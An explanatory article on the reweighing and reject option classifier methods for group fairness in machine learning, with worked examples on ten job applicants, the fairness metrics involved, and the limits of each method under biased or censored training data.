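# Reweighing and the reject option classifier: how two group fairness methods work and what biased or censored training data does to them

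## What problem do these methods address, and how is group fairness measured?

Reweighing and the reject option classifier are methods for reducing differences in how a machine-learning classifier treats social groups. A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as loan applicants who will repay and those who will not. Institutions usually train classifiers on records of their own past cases, and those records may favour one group. Reweighing gives each past case a weight so that group and outcome are statistically independent in the weighted data, then trains the classifier on that data. The reject option classifier leaves the trained model alone and changes its least certain decisions in favour of the disadvantaged group.

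Both methods deal with binary decisions in which one answer is favourable, such as granting a loan or offering a job. For each past case, the institution has a set of features, such as income or education, and a label that records the outcome, such as whether the borrower repaid or whether the firm hired the applicant. The label is positive when the outcome is desirable. Each person also has a sensitive attribute, such as sex or ethnicity. In the basic version of both methods, this attribute has two values, which mark an advantaged and a disadvantaged group.

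A learning algorithm fits a model to part of the records, the training data. The developer then checks the model on records held back from training, the test data, because a model can reproduce the cases it was trained on and still do badly on new ones. Many models use a person's features to estimate the probability that the person's label is positive. This estimate is called the posterior probability, and a cut-off, often 50%, turns it into a decision. Because training fits the model's predictions to the labels, a model trained on records in which men got most of the jobs will tend to give most of the jobs to men.

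A developer who wants to prevent this can intervene before, during or after training. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (Caton and Haas, 2020) divides the literature in this way, into pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing. Reweighing is a pre-processing method. The reject option classifier is a post-processing method, and AIF360, an open-source library of fairness algorithms, lists it as one. *Learning Fair Classifiers* (Zafar, Gomez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2015) describes an in-processing method that maximises accuracy while limiting the covariance between the sensitive attribute and each person's distance from the model's decision boundary. This requires access to the function that the algorithm optimises. Pre- and post-processing do not, so a developer can keep using a standard learning library, but Caton and Haas point out that neither gives direct control over what the algorithm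 optimises. Reweighing uses the sensitive attribute only in training, whereas the reject option classifier requires it at the moment of decision, for applicants whose cases are uncertain.

### Ten job applicants

*Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) illustrates the problem with ten invented applicants. The outcome column shows whether the selection procedure accepted the person. The last column shows the posterior probability from a naive Bayes classifier fitted to the same ten people. A naive Bayes classifier treats the features as independent of one another within each class.

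| Sex | Ethnicity | Highest degree | Job type | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | Native | High school | Board | + | 98% |
| M | Native | University | Board | + | 89% |
| M | Native | High school | Board | + | 98% |
| M | Non-native | High school | Healthcare | + | 69% |
| M | Non-native | University | Healthcare | − | 30% |
| F | Non-native | University | Education | − | 2% |
| F | Native | High school | Education | − | 40% |
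| F | Native | None | Healthcare | + | 76% |
| F | Non-native | University | Education | − | 2% |
| F | Native | High school | Board | + | 93% |

Four of the five men and two of the five women have a positive label. These shares, 80% and 40%, are the base rates of the two groups. A classifier's selection rate for a group is the share of that group to whom it gives the favourable decision. With a cut-off of 50%, the scores reproduce all ten labels, so the selection rates are also 80% and 40%.

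### Measures of group fairness

Write S for the group, with *a* for advantaged and *d* for disadvantaged, Y for the label and Ŷ for the classifier's decision. The two oldest measures compare selection rates:

statistical parity difference = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | S = d)

disparate impact ratio = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = d) / P(Ŷ = 1 | S = a)

For the ten applicants, the difference is 80% − 40% = 40 percentage points and the ratio is 40/80 = 0.5. Statistical parity, often called demographic parity, means a difference of zero and a ratio of one. Kamiran and Calders call the difference "discrimination" and use the same formula on the labels of a data set, with Y in place of Ŷ.

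The ratio comes from American employment regulation. Under the four-fifths rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), enforcement agencies look for groups whose selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) turned the rule into a formula for data sets in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*. However, *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) stresses that a ratio under 0.8 is not the same as disparate impact in law.

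A ratio of 0.5 fails the rule by a wide margin, but the sample is only ten people. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) notes that the regulation itself gives less weight to large gaps based on small numbers. If an employer chose six of these ten people at random, men would take at least four of the six places about 26% of the time, so the example illustrates the arithmetic but doesn't prove anything about the employer.

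The difference between selection rates and their ratio can lead to very different conclusions. Suppose one classifier selects 90% of the advantaged group and 80% of the disadvantaged group, and another selects 15% and 5%. The difference is 10 percentage points for both. The ratio is 0.89 for the first classifier, which passes the four-fifths rule, and 0.33 for the second, where an advantaged applicant is three times as likely to succeed. Zafar and colleagues prefer the ratio because the difference can understate discrimination when selection rates are small. Kamiran and Calders chose the difference because it has a plain meaning and forms the numerator of the usual statistical test for unequal proportions, but they concede that similar arguments would support a ratio. The ratio can also understate a disparity when selection rates are high, since the first classifier passes the four-fifths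 rule but rejects disadvantaged applicants at twice the rate of advantaged ones, 20% against 10%.

Neither measure involves the label. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object to statistical parity on two grounds. A classifier can satisfy it by accepting qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the percentages match; they expect this to happen of its own accord where one group has little training data. And when base rates differ, statistical parity rules out even the perfect classifier, the one with Ŷ = Y for everybody. They propose two criteria that compare people with the same label:

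equalized odds: P(Ŷ = 1 | S = a, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = d, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

equal opportunity: the same equation, for y = 1 only

When y = 1, the equation concerns true positive rates, the share of people with a positive label whom the classifier accepts. When y = 0, it concerns false positive rates, the share of people with a negative label whom it accepts. Equal opportunity in lending means that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whatever their group, but it places no condition on those who would default. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) gives the example of a model that picks employees to dismiss. The false positives are good workers who lose their jobs, and equal opportunity does not limit how much the rate of such errors can differ between groups.

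Moving the cut-off for the ten applicants pulls the measures apart:

| Cut-off | Men selected | Women selected | Difference | Ratio | True positive rate (men, women) | False positive rate (men, women) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 20 points | 0.75 | 100%, 100% | 0%, 33% |
| 50% | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 40 points | 0.50 | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% |
| 75% | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 20 points | 0.67 | 75%, 100% | 0%, 0% |
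| 80% | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 40 points | 0.33 | 75%, 50% | 0%, 0% |

At 50% the classifier satisfies equalized odds but violates statistical parity, because the selection rates differ by 40 percentage points. At 35% it still satisfies equal opportunity but no longer satisfies equalized odds, because it accepts one of the three women with a negative label. At 75% the gap in selection rates falls to 20 points, but the classifier violates equal opportunity because it accepts a smaller share of the men with a positive label than of the women with one.

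Which measure to use depends on what the label records. If Y is whether a borrower repaid, the objections to statistical parity are serious. But in the applicant data, Y is the employer's own decision, so equalized odds at the 50% cut-off means only that the model copies those decisions equally well for both sexes. If the decisions were prejudiced, the model's predictions are too. Kamiran and Calders were mainly concerned with this situation, and they set out to reduce the statistical parity difference.

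### Why deleting the sensitive attribute is not enough

Hardt and colleagues use the name "fairness through unawareness" for removing the column for sex and training on the rest. They reject this approach because other features usually carry the same information. Among the ten applicants, a man and a woman who are both natives with a high-school diploma and applied for a board position score 98% and 93%, respectively. They differ only in sex, so the model does use it, and deleting the column would close that gap. But three of the five women and none of the men applied for jobs in education, and the employer rejected all three. A rule that rejects everyone who applies in education and accepts everyone else doesn't use sex, and it matches nine of the ten labels. Yet it accepts all five men and only two of the five women, a difference of 60 points, which is wider than the gap in the labels themselves.

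Kamiran and Calders measured the effect of deleting the sensitive attribute on real data. They trained a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a sequence of yes-or-no questions, with and without the attribute and compared the statistical parity differences. On Census Income, where the task is to predict which of 48,842 Americans earn more than $50,000 a year, deletion did not reduce the difference between men and women, which was 16.48 points with the attribute and 16.65 without. This is probably because the remaining columns include family role, with "husband" and "wife" among its values. On the Dutch census of 2001, where the task was to predict who holds a prestigious occupation, deletion cut the difference roughly in half, from 34.91 to 17.92 points. The difference changed little on two other data sets. It fell from 11.09 to 9.32 points on German credit records, and from 40.14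 to 38.07 on a set of American communities divided by the share of Black residents and labelled by their level of violent crime.

They call this the redlining effect, after the colour-coded maps on which American banks marked the districts where they would not lend, which made address a proxy for race. How much of the gap remains after deleting the sensitive attribute depends on the other features in the data, and the Dutch result shows that deletion sometimes helps a good deal. A developer can also delete the features that correlate most with the sensitive attribute, but in Kamiran and Calders's experiments each further deletion tended to reduce both accuracy and discrimination.

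### Origins of the two methods

Research on discrimination in data mining began with detection. In 2008, Dino Pedreschi, Salvatore Ruggieri and Franco Turini published a method for finding discriminatory rules in decision records. In 2009, Kamiran and Calders worked on training a classifier on discriminatory records without passing the discrimination on. Their first technique, massaging, changed some of the training labels. Later that year, a workshop paper by Calders, Kamiran and Mykola Pechenizkiy introduced reweighing to get a similar result without changing any labels. The journal article that most later work cites for reweighing appeared online in December 2011 and in print in 2012, so citations give either year. Kamiran, Asim Karim and Xiangliang Zhang presented the reject option classifier at a data mining conference in 2012. *Exploiting reject option in classification for social discrimination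 control* (Kamiran, Mansha and colleagues, 2018) covers it at greater length.

Kamiran and Calders motivate the work with three scenarios. The first is historical discrimination. An employment bureau wants to match candidates to jobs automatically and counts a match as successful if the company hired the person, but companies have systematically favoured white men for senior board positions. The second is combining data from several sources. Researchers survey patients in different hospitals with vague questions, such as whether the patient is anxious, and the interviewer who covers the Eindhoven area says yes more readily than the others. A model trained on the pooled answers would predict that people in Eindhoven are unusually anxious. In the third, the sensitive attribute is a proxy for something missing from the data. The risk to a bank depends partly on whether a borrower's family would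 help with the mortgage after a job loss, which the bank cannot observe. If family support varies with ethnicity, using ethnicity makes the bank's predictions more accurate, but Kamiran and Calders still consider this unethical and illegal.

No group measure can detect how these situations differ. In the first two, the labels are distorted; in the mortgage case, the labels are correct but a feature is missing. Hardt and colleagues proved more generally that data sets can have identical joint statistics of group, label and prediction even when they arose in different ways and call for different judgements about fairness. A 40-point gap between men and women could result from a prejudiced employer, careless record-keeping or a real difference in some unrecorded qualification, and identifying the cause requires knowing how the records were produced.

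### Label bias and censoring

Records can be flawed in two ways that are easy to confuse. One is label bias, which means that people are in the data but some of their recorded labels are wrong, more often in one group than in the other. In the employment bureau example, a woman who would have done well on the board, but whom the company passed over because of her sex, is in the file with all her features and a negative label.

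Censoring means that an earlier decision determines whether a person, or the person's outcome, appears in the training data. For example, a bank that wants to predict repayment can learn only from people it has lent money to. Applicants it refused never had the chance to repay or default, so they have no label. But the bank intends to use its classifier on everyone who applies, so the target population is all applicants, and past borrowers are only a selected part of it. A classifier that selects groups at equal rates among past borrowers may not do so among all applicants.

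## How does reweighing work, and what does it guarantee?

Reweighing removes the statistical link between group and label by making some training cases count for more than others. A person in group s with label y gets the weight

W(s, y) = P(S = s) × P(Y = y) / P(S = s, Y = y)

The numerator is the share of the data that this combination of group and label would make up if group and label were independent, and the denominator is its actual share. The weight is above 1 for combinations that are rarer than independence implies and below 1 for those that are more common.

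To apply the method, a developer counts the people in each of the four combinations, computes the four weights and trains a classifier that can take them into account, for instance by treating one person as 1.5 people when it counts frequencies. Features and labels stay as they were, and there is nothing to tune. Kamiran and Calders work out the weights for the ten job applicants:

| Group and label | People | Share if independent | Actual share | Weight | Weighted count |
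|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, positive | 2 | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 3 |
| Women, negative | 3 | 20% | 30% | 0.67 | 2 |
| Men, positive | 4 | 30% | 40% | 0.75 | 3 |
| Men, negative | 1 | 20% | 10% | 2 | 2 |

In the weighted data, both groups have three positive labels out of five, so the gap of 40 percentage points has gone. This works for any data set in which all four combinations occur. Among n people, a combination has n × P(s, y) members, so its total weight is n × P(s, y) × W(s, y) = n × P(s) × P(y). The weighted share of positive labels in group s is therefore

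P(s)P(Y = 1) / [P(s)P(Y = 1) + P(s)P(Y = 0)] = P(Y = 1)

The right-hand side does not depend on s, so both groups end up with the overall base rate, and the statistical parity difference of the weighted labels is zero. Reweighing also preserves the size of each group and the overall base rate. Kamiran and Calders wanted to keep the overall rate because a bank or a university often has a fixed number of loans or places to give out.

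### Reweighing as a pair of thresholds

Suppose a learner sees the group and is flexible enough to estimate the posterior probability correctly for every combination of features and group. The weights multiply the positive cases in group s by W(s, 1) and the negative cases by W(s, 0), so the learner's estimate of the odds (the probability of a positive label divided by the probability of a negative one) becomes

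weighted odds = original odds × W(s, 1) / W(s, 0)

When the weight formula goes into this ratio, P(s) cancels:

W(s, 1) / W(s, 0) = [P(Y = 1) / P(Y = 0)] / [P(Y = 1 | s) / P(Y = 0 | s)]

Reweighing multiplies each person's odds of a positive label by the overall odds divided by the odds in that person's group. Among the ten applicants, the overall odds are 6 to 4, or 1.5. The women's odds are 2 to 3 and the men's are 4 to 1, so reweighing multiplies every woman's odds by 2.25 and every man's by 0.375.

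A cut-off of 50% corresponds to odds of 1. A woman now reaches it if her original odds were at least 1/2.25 = 0.44, or a posterior probability of 0.31. A man needs original odds of at least 2.67, or a probability of 0.73. For this ideal learner, training on reweighed data and using one cut-off gives the same decisions as training on the original data and using group-specific thresholds of 0.31 and 0.73.

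Elkan (2001) proved in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that multiplying the weight of the negative examples by p/(1 − p) moves a classifier's effective threshold from 50% to p. Among the women, negative examples weigh 0.67/1.5 = 0.44 times as much as positive ones, which again gives p = 0.31. The proof requires that weighting leave the distribution of features unchanged among the positive examples and among the negative ones. *Weighting-Based Strategies for Classification* (2026) includes this requirement in its definition of class weighting, where weights depend only on the label. In reweighing, the distribution stays unchanged within each combination of group and label, because everyone in a combination gets the same weight.

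Applying the two thresholds to the applicants' original scores changes two decisions. A woman who scored 40% is now selected and a man who scored 69% is rejected, which leaves three women and three men. Retraining the naive Bayes classifier on the weighted table selects the same six people, but does so by changing the scores. The woman now scores 69% and the man 44%. Men and women are equally common in both classes of the weighted data, so sex no longer affects the naive Bayes score, but the effects of the other features change. Applying in healthcare used to count slightly in an applicant's favour and now counts against them, because the one man with a negative label applied in healthcare and he counts double.

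### Balanced labels, unequal decisions

The exact parity in this example is a coincidence. The proof above covers only the training labels. *Building classifiers with independency constraints* (2009), the workshop paper that introduced reweighing, aims for models whose predictions are independent of a binary attribute, but Kamiran and Calders claim only that a classifier trained on balanced data is likely to discriminate less.

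The two can be far apart. Suppose an employer has records on 100 men and 100 women. In both groups, 80% of people with a degree and 20% of people without one have a positive label, but 75 of the men and only 25 of the women have a degree.

| Group | Degree | People | Positive labels | Posterior before | Posterior after | Decision, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Yes | 75 | 60 | 80% | 68% | Accept |
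| Men | No | 25 | 5 | 20% | 12% | Reject |
| Women | Yes | 25 | 20 | 80% | 88% | Accept |
| Women | No | 75 | 15 | 20% | 32% | Reject |

The base rates are 65% and 35%, and reweighing brings both to 50%. The posterior probabilities move by up to 12 points, but none crosses the cut-off. The classifier still accepts 75% of the men and 25% of the women, and this 50-point gap is wider than the 30-point gap in the original labels. Reweighing equalises the average posterior probability across the weighted groups, but the selection rate depends on how many people's probabilities are above the cut-off. The applicants the classifier will be used on also have no weights.

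*FairReweighing* (Xi and Yu, 2025) proves that a model trained with these weights satisfies equalized odds on its training data if the features are independent of the group once the label is known. Under that condition, the weighted posterior probability is the same function of the features for both groups. People with the same label also have the same mix of features whatever their group, so the model accepts them at the same rate. But the groups' selection rates still differ by the gap in base rates multiplied by the difference between the true and false positive rates. With base rates of 80% and 40%, a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%, selection rates differ by 40 × 0.6 = 24 percentage points. Even under this condition, then, reweighing narrows the gap in selection rates but does not close it.

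Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, found about the same thing in simulations where the features were unrelated to the group. When 13.5% of one group and 10% of the other had a positive label, reweighing cut the difference in selection rates from 4.1 to 2.1 percentage points for a logistic regression, a model that adds up the effects of the features on the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds). Their numbers show why about half of the gap remained. Among people with the same features, belonging to the group with more positive labels raised the log-odds of a positive label by 0.7. Reweighing subtracts only the difference between the groups' overall log-odds, which was about 0.34. The overall difference was smaller because many people had features that already made a positive label almost certain or almost impossible, so an extra 0.7 hardly changed their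 chances.

The same contrast between labels and predictions appears in real data. In *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness*, Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi (2025) measured label gaps of 19.5 points in the Census Income data, 13.5 in the COMPAS data on criminal defendants and 7.5 in the German credit data. Reweighing reduced all three gaps to 0.000 without changing the number of positive labels. When a logistic regression was trained on the reweighed census data, its predictions moved closer to parity but did not reach it. *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (2025) also reports simulations in which differences in selection rates and true positive rates remained after reweighing.

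### Learners that respond weakly to weights

The threshold argument assumes that a learner follows the weights, but Elkan argues that decision trees often don't. A tree grows by splitting the data on whichever feature best separates positive from negative cases. Elkan proves that one way of scoring the splits, a square-root formula that Kearns and Mansour suggested in 1996, picks the same feature whatever the balance of the two classes. Standard scores such as the Gini index and entropy can pick a different feature when the balance changes, but all these scores are similar enough that the effect is usually small. The weights can still change which class has the majority at the end of a branch, and they strongly affect pruning, the step that cuts branches back. Elkan's result concerns weights that depend only on the label, so it applies only partly to reweighing, whose weights also depend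 on the group. In reweighed data, a first split on sex does not separate positive from negative cases at all, however strongly sex predicted the original labels. In the simulations by Ionescu and colleagues, reweighing had smaller effects on tree-based models than on logistic regression, partly because the trees' error rates differed less between groups to begin with.

Weights can have almost no effect on large neural networks. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) found that weights influence a deep network early in training, but that the effect fades if the network can separate the training data perfectly. Once the network classifies every training case correctly and with confidence, its error on each case is close to zero, so multiplying that error by a weight of 1.5 or 0.67 makes little difference. L2 regularisation, which penalises large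 parameters, restored some of the effect, but Byrd and Lipton point out that nobody knows how much regularisation produces the intended weighting. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the test on an unbalanced set of images and found no difference between networks trained with and without weights. The loss function, the formula that turns errors into a number to minimise, may be part of the cause. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) notes that earlier demonstrations of the failure all used losses that shrink exponentially as the model grows more confident.

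The trouble comes from fitting the training data perfectly, not from using a neural network. Ionescu and colleagues trained a small network with two hidden layers on 7,000 cases, and reweighing affected it about as much as it affected logistic regression.

### Models that do not see the group

Kamiran and Calders did not want the classifier to use the sensitive attribute when making decisions. They considered it contradictory to decide by group in order to stop decisions from depending on group, and they worried about legal liability for reverse discrimination. But a model without that attribute as an input cannot apply a different threshold to each group. For each set of features, it learns a blend of the two groups' shifts, weighted by how many men and women have those features. If nearly all applicants in education are women, applying there raises a man's score as well as a woman's. A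 woman whose record resembles a typical man's gets most of the men's reduction.

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, analyse methods of this kind, which use the group in training but hide it from the finished classifier. They show that these methods still treat the groups differently, through correlated features, and also discriminate between members of the same group according to how typical their features are. They conclude that explicit thresholds for each group generally give a better trade-off between accuracy and equal selection rates. On the Census Income data, however, Kamiran and Calders got very similar results whether or not the classifier saw each person's sex.

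### Massaging and sampling

Massaging, an older technique by Kamiran and Calders, ranks people with a preliminary classifier. It then changes negative labels to positive for the highest-scoring members of the disadvantaged group who had them, and positive labels to negative for the same number of the lowest-scoring members of the advantaged group. The number of swaps is the label gap multiplied by the sizes of the two groups and divided by the total, which for the ten applicants is 0.4 × 5 × 5 / 10 = 1. The swap affects the woman at 40% and the man at 69%, the same two people whose decisions the thresholds changed. Massaging therefore changes borderline cases, where a new label reduces accuracy least, but it replaces recorded labels with invented ones.

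Uniform sampling is for learners that cannot take weights. It draws people at random, with replacement, from each combination of group and label until the number drawn matches that combination's weighted count. Kamiran and Calders give an example with 40 people, in which the four combinations go from 8, 12, 12 and 8 people to 10 each. On average this has the same effect as reweighing, but the random draw adds noise and leaves some people's records out of the training data.

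Preferential sampling aims for the same counts but duplicates and removes the people closest to the decision boundary. The theory is that borderline decisions are the most likely to have been affected by prejudice. Among the ten applicants, it would duplicate the accepted woman who scored 76% and the rejected man who scored 30%, and remove the rejected woman at 40% and the accepted man at 69%. This moves the boundary more than random draws do. In Kamiran and Calders's experiments, massaging and preferential sampling generally balanced accuracy and discrimination better than reweighing or uniform sampling. But massaging and preferential sampling both depend on the preliminary classifier's ranking, which was learned from the biased records.

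### The assumption about base rates

All of these techniques give the two groups the same base rate. This makes sense if the true base rates are equal and the records are wrong, or if the institution has decided to treat the groups as equal regardless of their true base rates, but the data can't establish either condition.

Even when the true rates are equal, reweighing corrects totals rather than individuals. A woman whom the employer rejected out of prejudice keeps her negative label and gets the same weight of 0.67 as every other rejected woman. Kamiran and Calders chose this because the alternative would require assumptions about who had been mislabelled. The resulting thresholds can be wrong. Suppose 80% of both men and women are suitable, and the employer rejected half of the suitable women at random. The records would show base rates of 80% for men and 40% for women, as for the ten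 applicants. A woman's recorded posterior probability would then be half of the true one, so the correct threshold would be 0.25 for women and 0.50 for men. Reweighing sets them at 0.31 and 0.73, because it keeps the overall base rate at the recorded 60% and so makes part of the correction by raising the threshold for men.

If the base rates really differ, reweighing makes predictions worse for the group with the higher rate. Ionescu and colleagues examined this in a medical simulation with accurate labels, where a positive label means that a patient has a condition and a positive decision brings care. In one set-up, the minority made up 20% of the population, and 13.5% of its members had the condition, against 10% of the majority. Logistic regression missed 30.7% of the minority's cases without reweighing and 36.8% with it, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members of the group. The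 gap in miss rates between the groups narrowed, but about three quarters of the narrowing came from the rise in the minority's rate. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so a developer who checked only accuracy and parity would not have noticed the additional missed cases.

Reweighing does more harm to small groups because the overall odds lie close to those of the larger group. The log-odds of the group with the higher rate fell by 0.26 when it was the minority and by 0.07 when it was the majority. Across six types of classifier, the minority's miss rate rose by 3.9 to 6.2 points. With the decision tree, the two groups' miss rates were almost equal before reweighing and 4.3 points apart afterwards. Ionescu and colleagues add that reweighing would instead help a minority whose cases doctors under-record, as may happen with postpartum depression. That group's recorded rate would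 be too low, and reweighing would raise its predicted risk towards the true level.

### Small cells and several attributes

A weight is less reliable when it is based on fewer examples. In a worked example in *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025), only one of three minority employees was promoted. That employee has a weight of 1.8, so anything unusual about them also counts 1.8 times.

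Adding sensitive attributes makes the cells smaller. Splitting the ten applicants by sex, ethnicity and label gives eight cells, two of which are empty because no non-native woman has a positive label and no native man has a negative one. For the empty cells, the formula divides by zero, and no set of weights can give non-native women a base rate of 60%. Balancing one attribute at a time can make another less balanced. The weights for sex widen the gap in positive label rates between native and non-native applicants from 58 to 70 percentage points, mainly because they double the weight of a non-native man with a negative label.

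AIF360 computes one factor for each combination of group and label. By default, the groups are all intersections of the protected attributes in the data set. It multiplies any existing weights by these factors, so a developer can combine reweighing with survey weights. The original version of the library divides by the number of people in each combination without checking for zero. An empty combination therefore gets an infinite weight, which applies to nobody, and the remaining data stay unbalanced.

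*fairmodels* (2021), a package for the statistical language R, offers reweighing and both kinds of sampling, but users have to supply the scores for preferential sampling. Orange Data Mining, a visual analysis program, added a reweighing component when its standard models still ignored weights. Reweighing has no effect on such models, so Orange's developers also had to write a separate weighted logistic regression.

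### Extensions

Some later methods keep the four combinations but change the weights. *FairBalance* (2021) is designed for equalized odds. It weights each example by the size of its group divided by the size of its combination, so that positive and negative labels carry equal weight within every group. By the same algebra as above, this sets each group's threshold at its own base rate, 0.40 for the women and 0.80 for the men among the ten applicants. It differs from reweighing only in its target, which is a base rate of 50% instead of the overall base rate. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* replaces the formula with a genetic algorithm, which generates many candidate sets of weights, then repeatedly recombines and alters the best ones. The algorithm selects for both predictive performance and a chosen fairness measure, so it works on the model's predictions directly, but it requires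 training many models. *IFFair* (2025) weights individual examples by their influence, an estimate of how the trained model would change if one example counted for more.

Xi and Yu's FairReweighing extends the formula to regression, where the outcome is a number such as a grade average. An exact value may occur only once in such data, so counting combinations does not work. Xi and Yu replace the three probabilities with densities, estimated from either the number of neighbours within a fixed radius or a smooth curve fitted around the data points. The same approach covers continuous sensitive attributes, such as age, and several attributes at once. For ordinary classification, FairReweighing reduces to reweighing, and the two methods gave identical results on two data sets.

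Their fairness criterion is separation, which generalises equalized odds. It requires that predictions not depend on the group among people with the same actual outcome. They measure it with a ratio that equals 1 when this holds. For predictions of law students' first-year grades, the neighbour version brought the ratio for race from 1.24 to 1.03 with almost no increase in error. For crime rates in American communities, the ratio fell from 1.58 to 1.10, but the share of variance the model explained also fell, from 63% to 56%. FairReweighing came closer to separation than three earlier methods, though Xi and Yu acknowledge that none of those was designed for it. Like the guarantee for classification, their theoretical guarantee covers only the training data and requires the features to be independent of the group given the outcome.

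## How does the reject option classifier work, and what does it guarantee?

Reweighing balances the training labels but does not adjust the learner's decisions, so selection rates can still differ between groups. The reject option classifier adjusts the decisions directly and can use any model that produces posterior probabilities.

Write p for a person's posterior probability of a positive label. The model's confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p, so it is 60% for someone with p = 0.40. The developer chooses a number θ between 0.5 and 1. Everyone for whom the confidence is θ or less falls in the critical region, and the classifier then follows three rules:

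1. It gives the favourable decision to members of the disadvantaged group in the critical region.
2. It gives the unfavourable decision to members of the advantaged group in the critical region.
3. It applies the usual 50% cut-off to everyone else.

The name comes from C. K. Chow's 1970 analysis of classifiers that leave doubtful cases unlabelled, which is called the reject option. Kamiran, Karim and Zhang use Chow's test to find the doubtful cases, but then label them by group, so every applicant gets a decision.

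### Two thresholds

The confidence is at most θ when p lies between 1 − θ and θ. In the disadvantaged group, the classifier accepts people in this band, and the usual cut-off accepts those above it. In the advantaged group, it refuses people in the band as well as those below it. The three rules therefore reduce to two:

disadvantaged group: accept if p ≥ 1 − θ

advantaged group: accept if p > θ

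These are group-specific thresholds at equal distances from 50%, which is a simple choice but not necessarily the most accurate one.

Kamiran and colleagues also derive the thresholds from the costs of errors. Correct decisions cost nothing, and errors cost the following:

| Error | Disadvantaged group | Advantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing someone with a positive label | θ/(1 − θ) | 1 |
| Accepting someone with a negative label | 1 | θ/(1 − θ) |

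Accepting a disadvantaged applicant is a mistake with probability 1 − p, and refusing the same applicant is a mistake with probability p. Accepting has the lower expected cost, or an equal one, when

1 − p ≤ p × θ/(1 − θ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − θ and cancelling pθ leaves p ≥ 1 − θ. For an advantaged applicant, the condition is (1 − p) × θ/(1 − θ) ≤ p, which simplifies to p ≥ θ. The two derivations differ only for an advantaged applicant whose p is exactly θ, where the expected costs are equal.

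At θ = 0.6, wrongly refusing a disadvantaged applicant counts as 1.5 times as bad as wrongly accepting one. This ratio rises to 2.33 at θ = 0.7 and to 9 at θ = 0.9. For advantaged applicants the ratio is reversed, so wrongly accepting one counts as the worse error.

The reject option classifier makes the same decisions as a classifier that multiplies the odds of disadvantaged applicants by θ/(1 − θ), divides those of advantaged applicants by the same ratio, and uses a 50% cut-off for everyone. Reweighing changes the odds in a similar way. For the ten job applicants, it multiplied the women's odds by 2.25 and divided the men's by 2.67, while the reject option classifier with θ = 0.7 multiplies and divides by 2.33. The base rates determine the two factors in reweighing, whereas the developer chooses θ.

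Changing uncertain decisions reduces accuracy only slightly. If p is 50%, either decision is equally likely to match the label, so a change doesn't reduce accuracy on average. At 40%, switching from refusal to acceptance lowers the chance of a match from 60% to 40%. Kamiran and colleagues point out that getting all of the most uncertain cases wrong would add no more expected loss than getting any other set of the same size wrong.

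### The ten applicants

At θ = 0.7, the critical region runs from 30% to 70% and contains three of the ten applicants. The classifier accepts the woman who scored 40% and refuses the man who scored 69%, the same two changes that reweighing produced. It also refuses the man who scored exactly 30%, but he falls below the usual cut-off anyway. Three of the five men and three of the five women are now accepted. Two decisions contradict the recorded labels, because the employer refused this woman and accepted the man who scored 69%.

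| θ | Critical region | Men accepted | Women accepted | Difference | Labels contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | None | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 40 points | 0 |
| 0.65 | 35% to 65% | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 20 points | 1 |
| 0.70 | 30% to 70% | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 points | 2 |
| 0.90 | 10% to 90% | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −20 points | 3 |

Parity holds from θ = 0.69 until θ reaches 0.89, when the man who scored 89% enters the region and the gap reverses. At 0.98 the classifier accepts all the women and none of the men. The algorithm doesn't stop at parity by itself, so the developer has to find a θ that produces it.

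### Merit plus bias

Low cost is one reason to change uncertain decisions. Kamiran and colleagues give another, based on an earlier model of how prejudice gets into records. A decision-maker first gives each person a merit score m without regard to group. Bias then shifts the score by a fixed amount b:

m* = m + b for the advantaged group

m* = m − b for the disadvantaged group

The decision depends on m*. If the pass mark is 50 and b is 5, a woman with a merit score of 52 fails and a man with 47 passes. Anyone who scores 80 passes and anyone who scores 20 fails, regardless of sex. The bias affects only people within b of the pass mark, whom the critical region is meant to capture. The region's half-width, η = θ − 0.5, corresponds roughly to b. Kamiran and colleagues suggest estimating η from a data set without discrimination, if one exists, or asking an expert to examine borderline decisions.

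Auditors can also use the model to rank past decisions. For a refused member of the disadvantaged group, the "discrimination potential" is p − (0.5 − η). For an accepted member of the advantaged group, the "favouritism potential" is (0.5 + η) − p. With η = 0.2, the woman at 40% scores 0.10 and the man at 69% scores 0.01, so auditors would review her case first.

A fixed shift is plausible when assessors score everyone on a common scale and small favours decide borderline cases. Kamiran and colleagues compare it to an admissions committee with a few prejudiced members, who can block borderline female applicants but not the strongest ones.

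It is much less plausible when prejudice excludes a group outright. An employer who never appoints women to the board turns down the best female candidates along with the borderline ones. Two of the women among the ten applicants score 2%, and both applied in education, where the employer accepted nobody. If the employer refuses people there because most of them are women, these two are victims of discrimination, but any θ below 0.98 leaves them rejected. The Alan Turing Institute's online guide to the method, *Reject Option Classification*, lists the failure to correct bias in confident predictions among the method's limitations.

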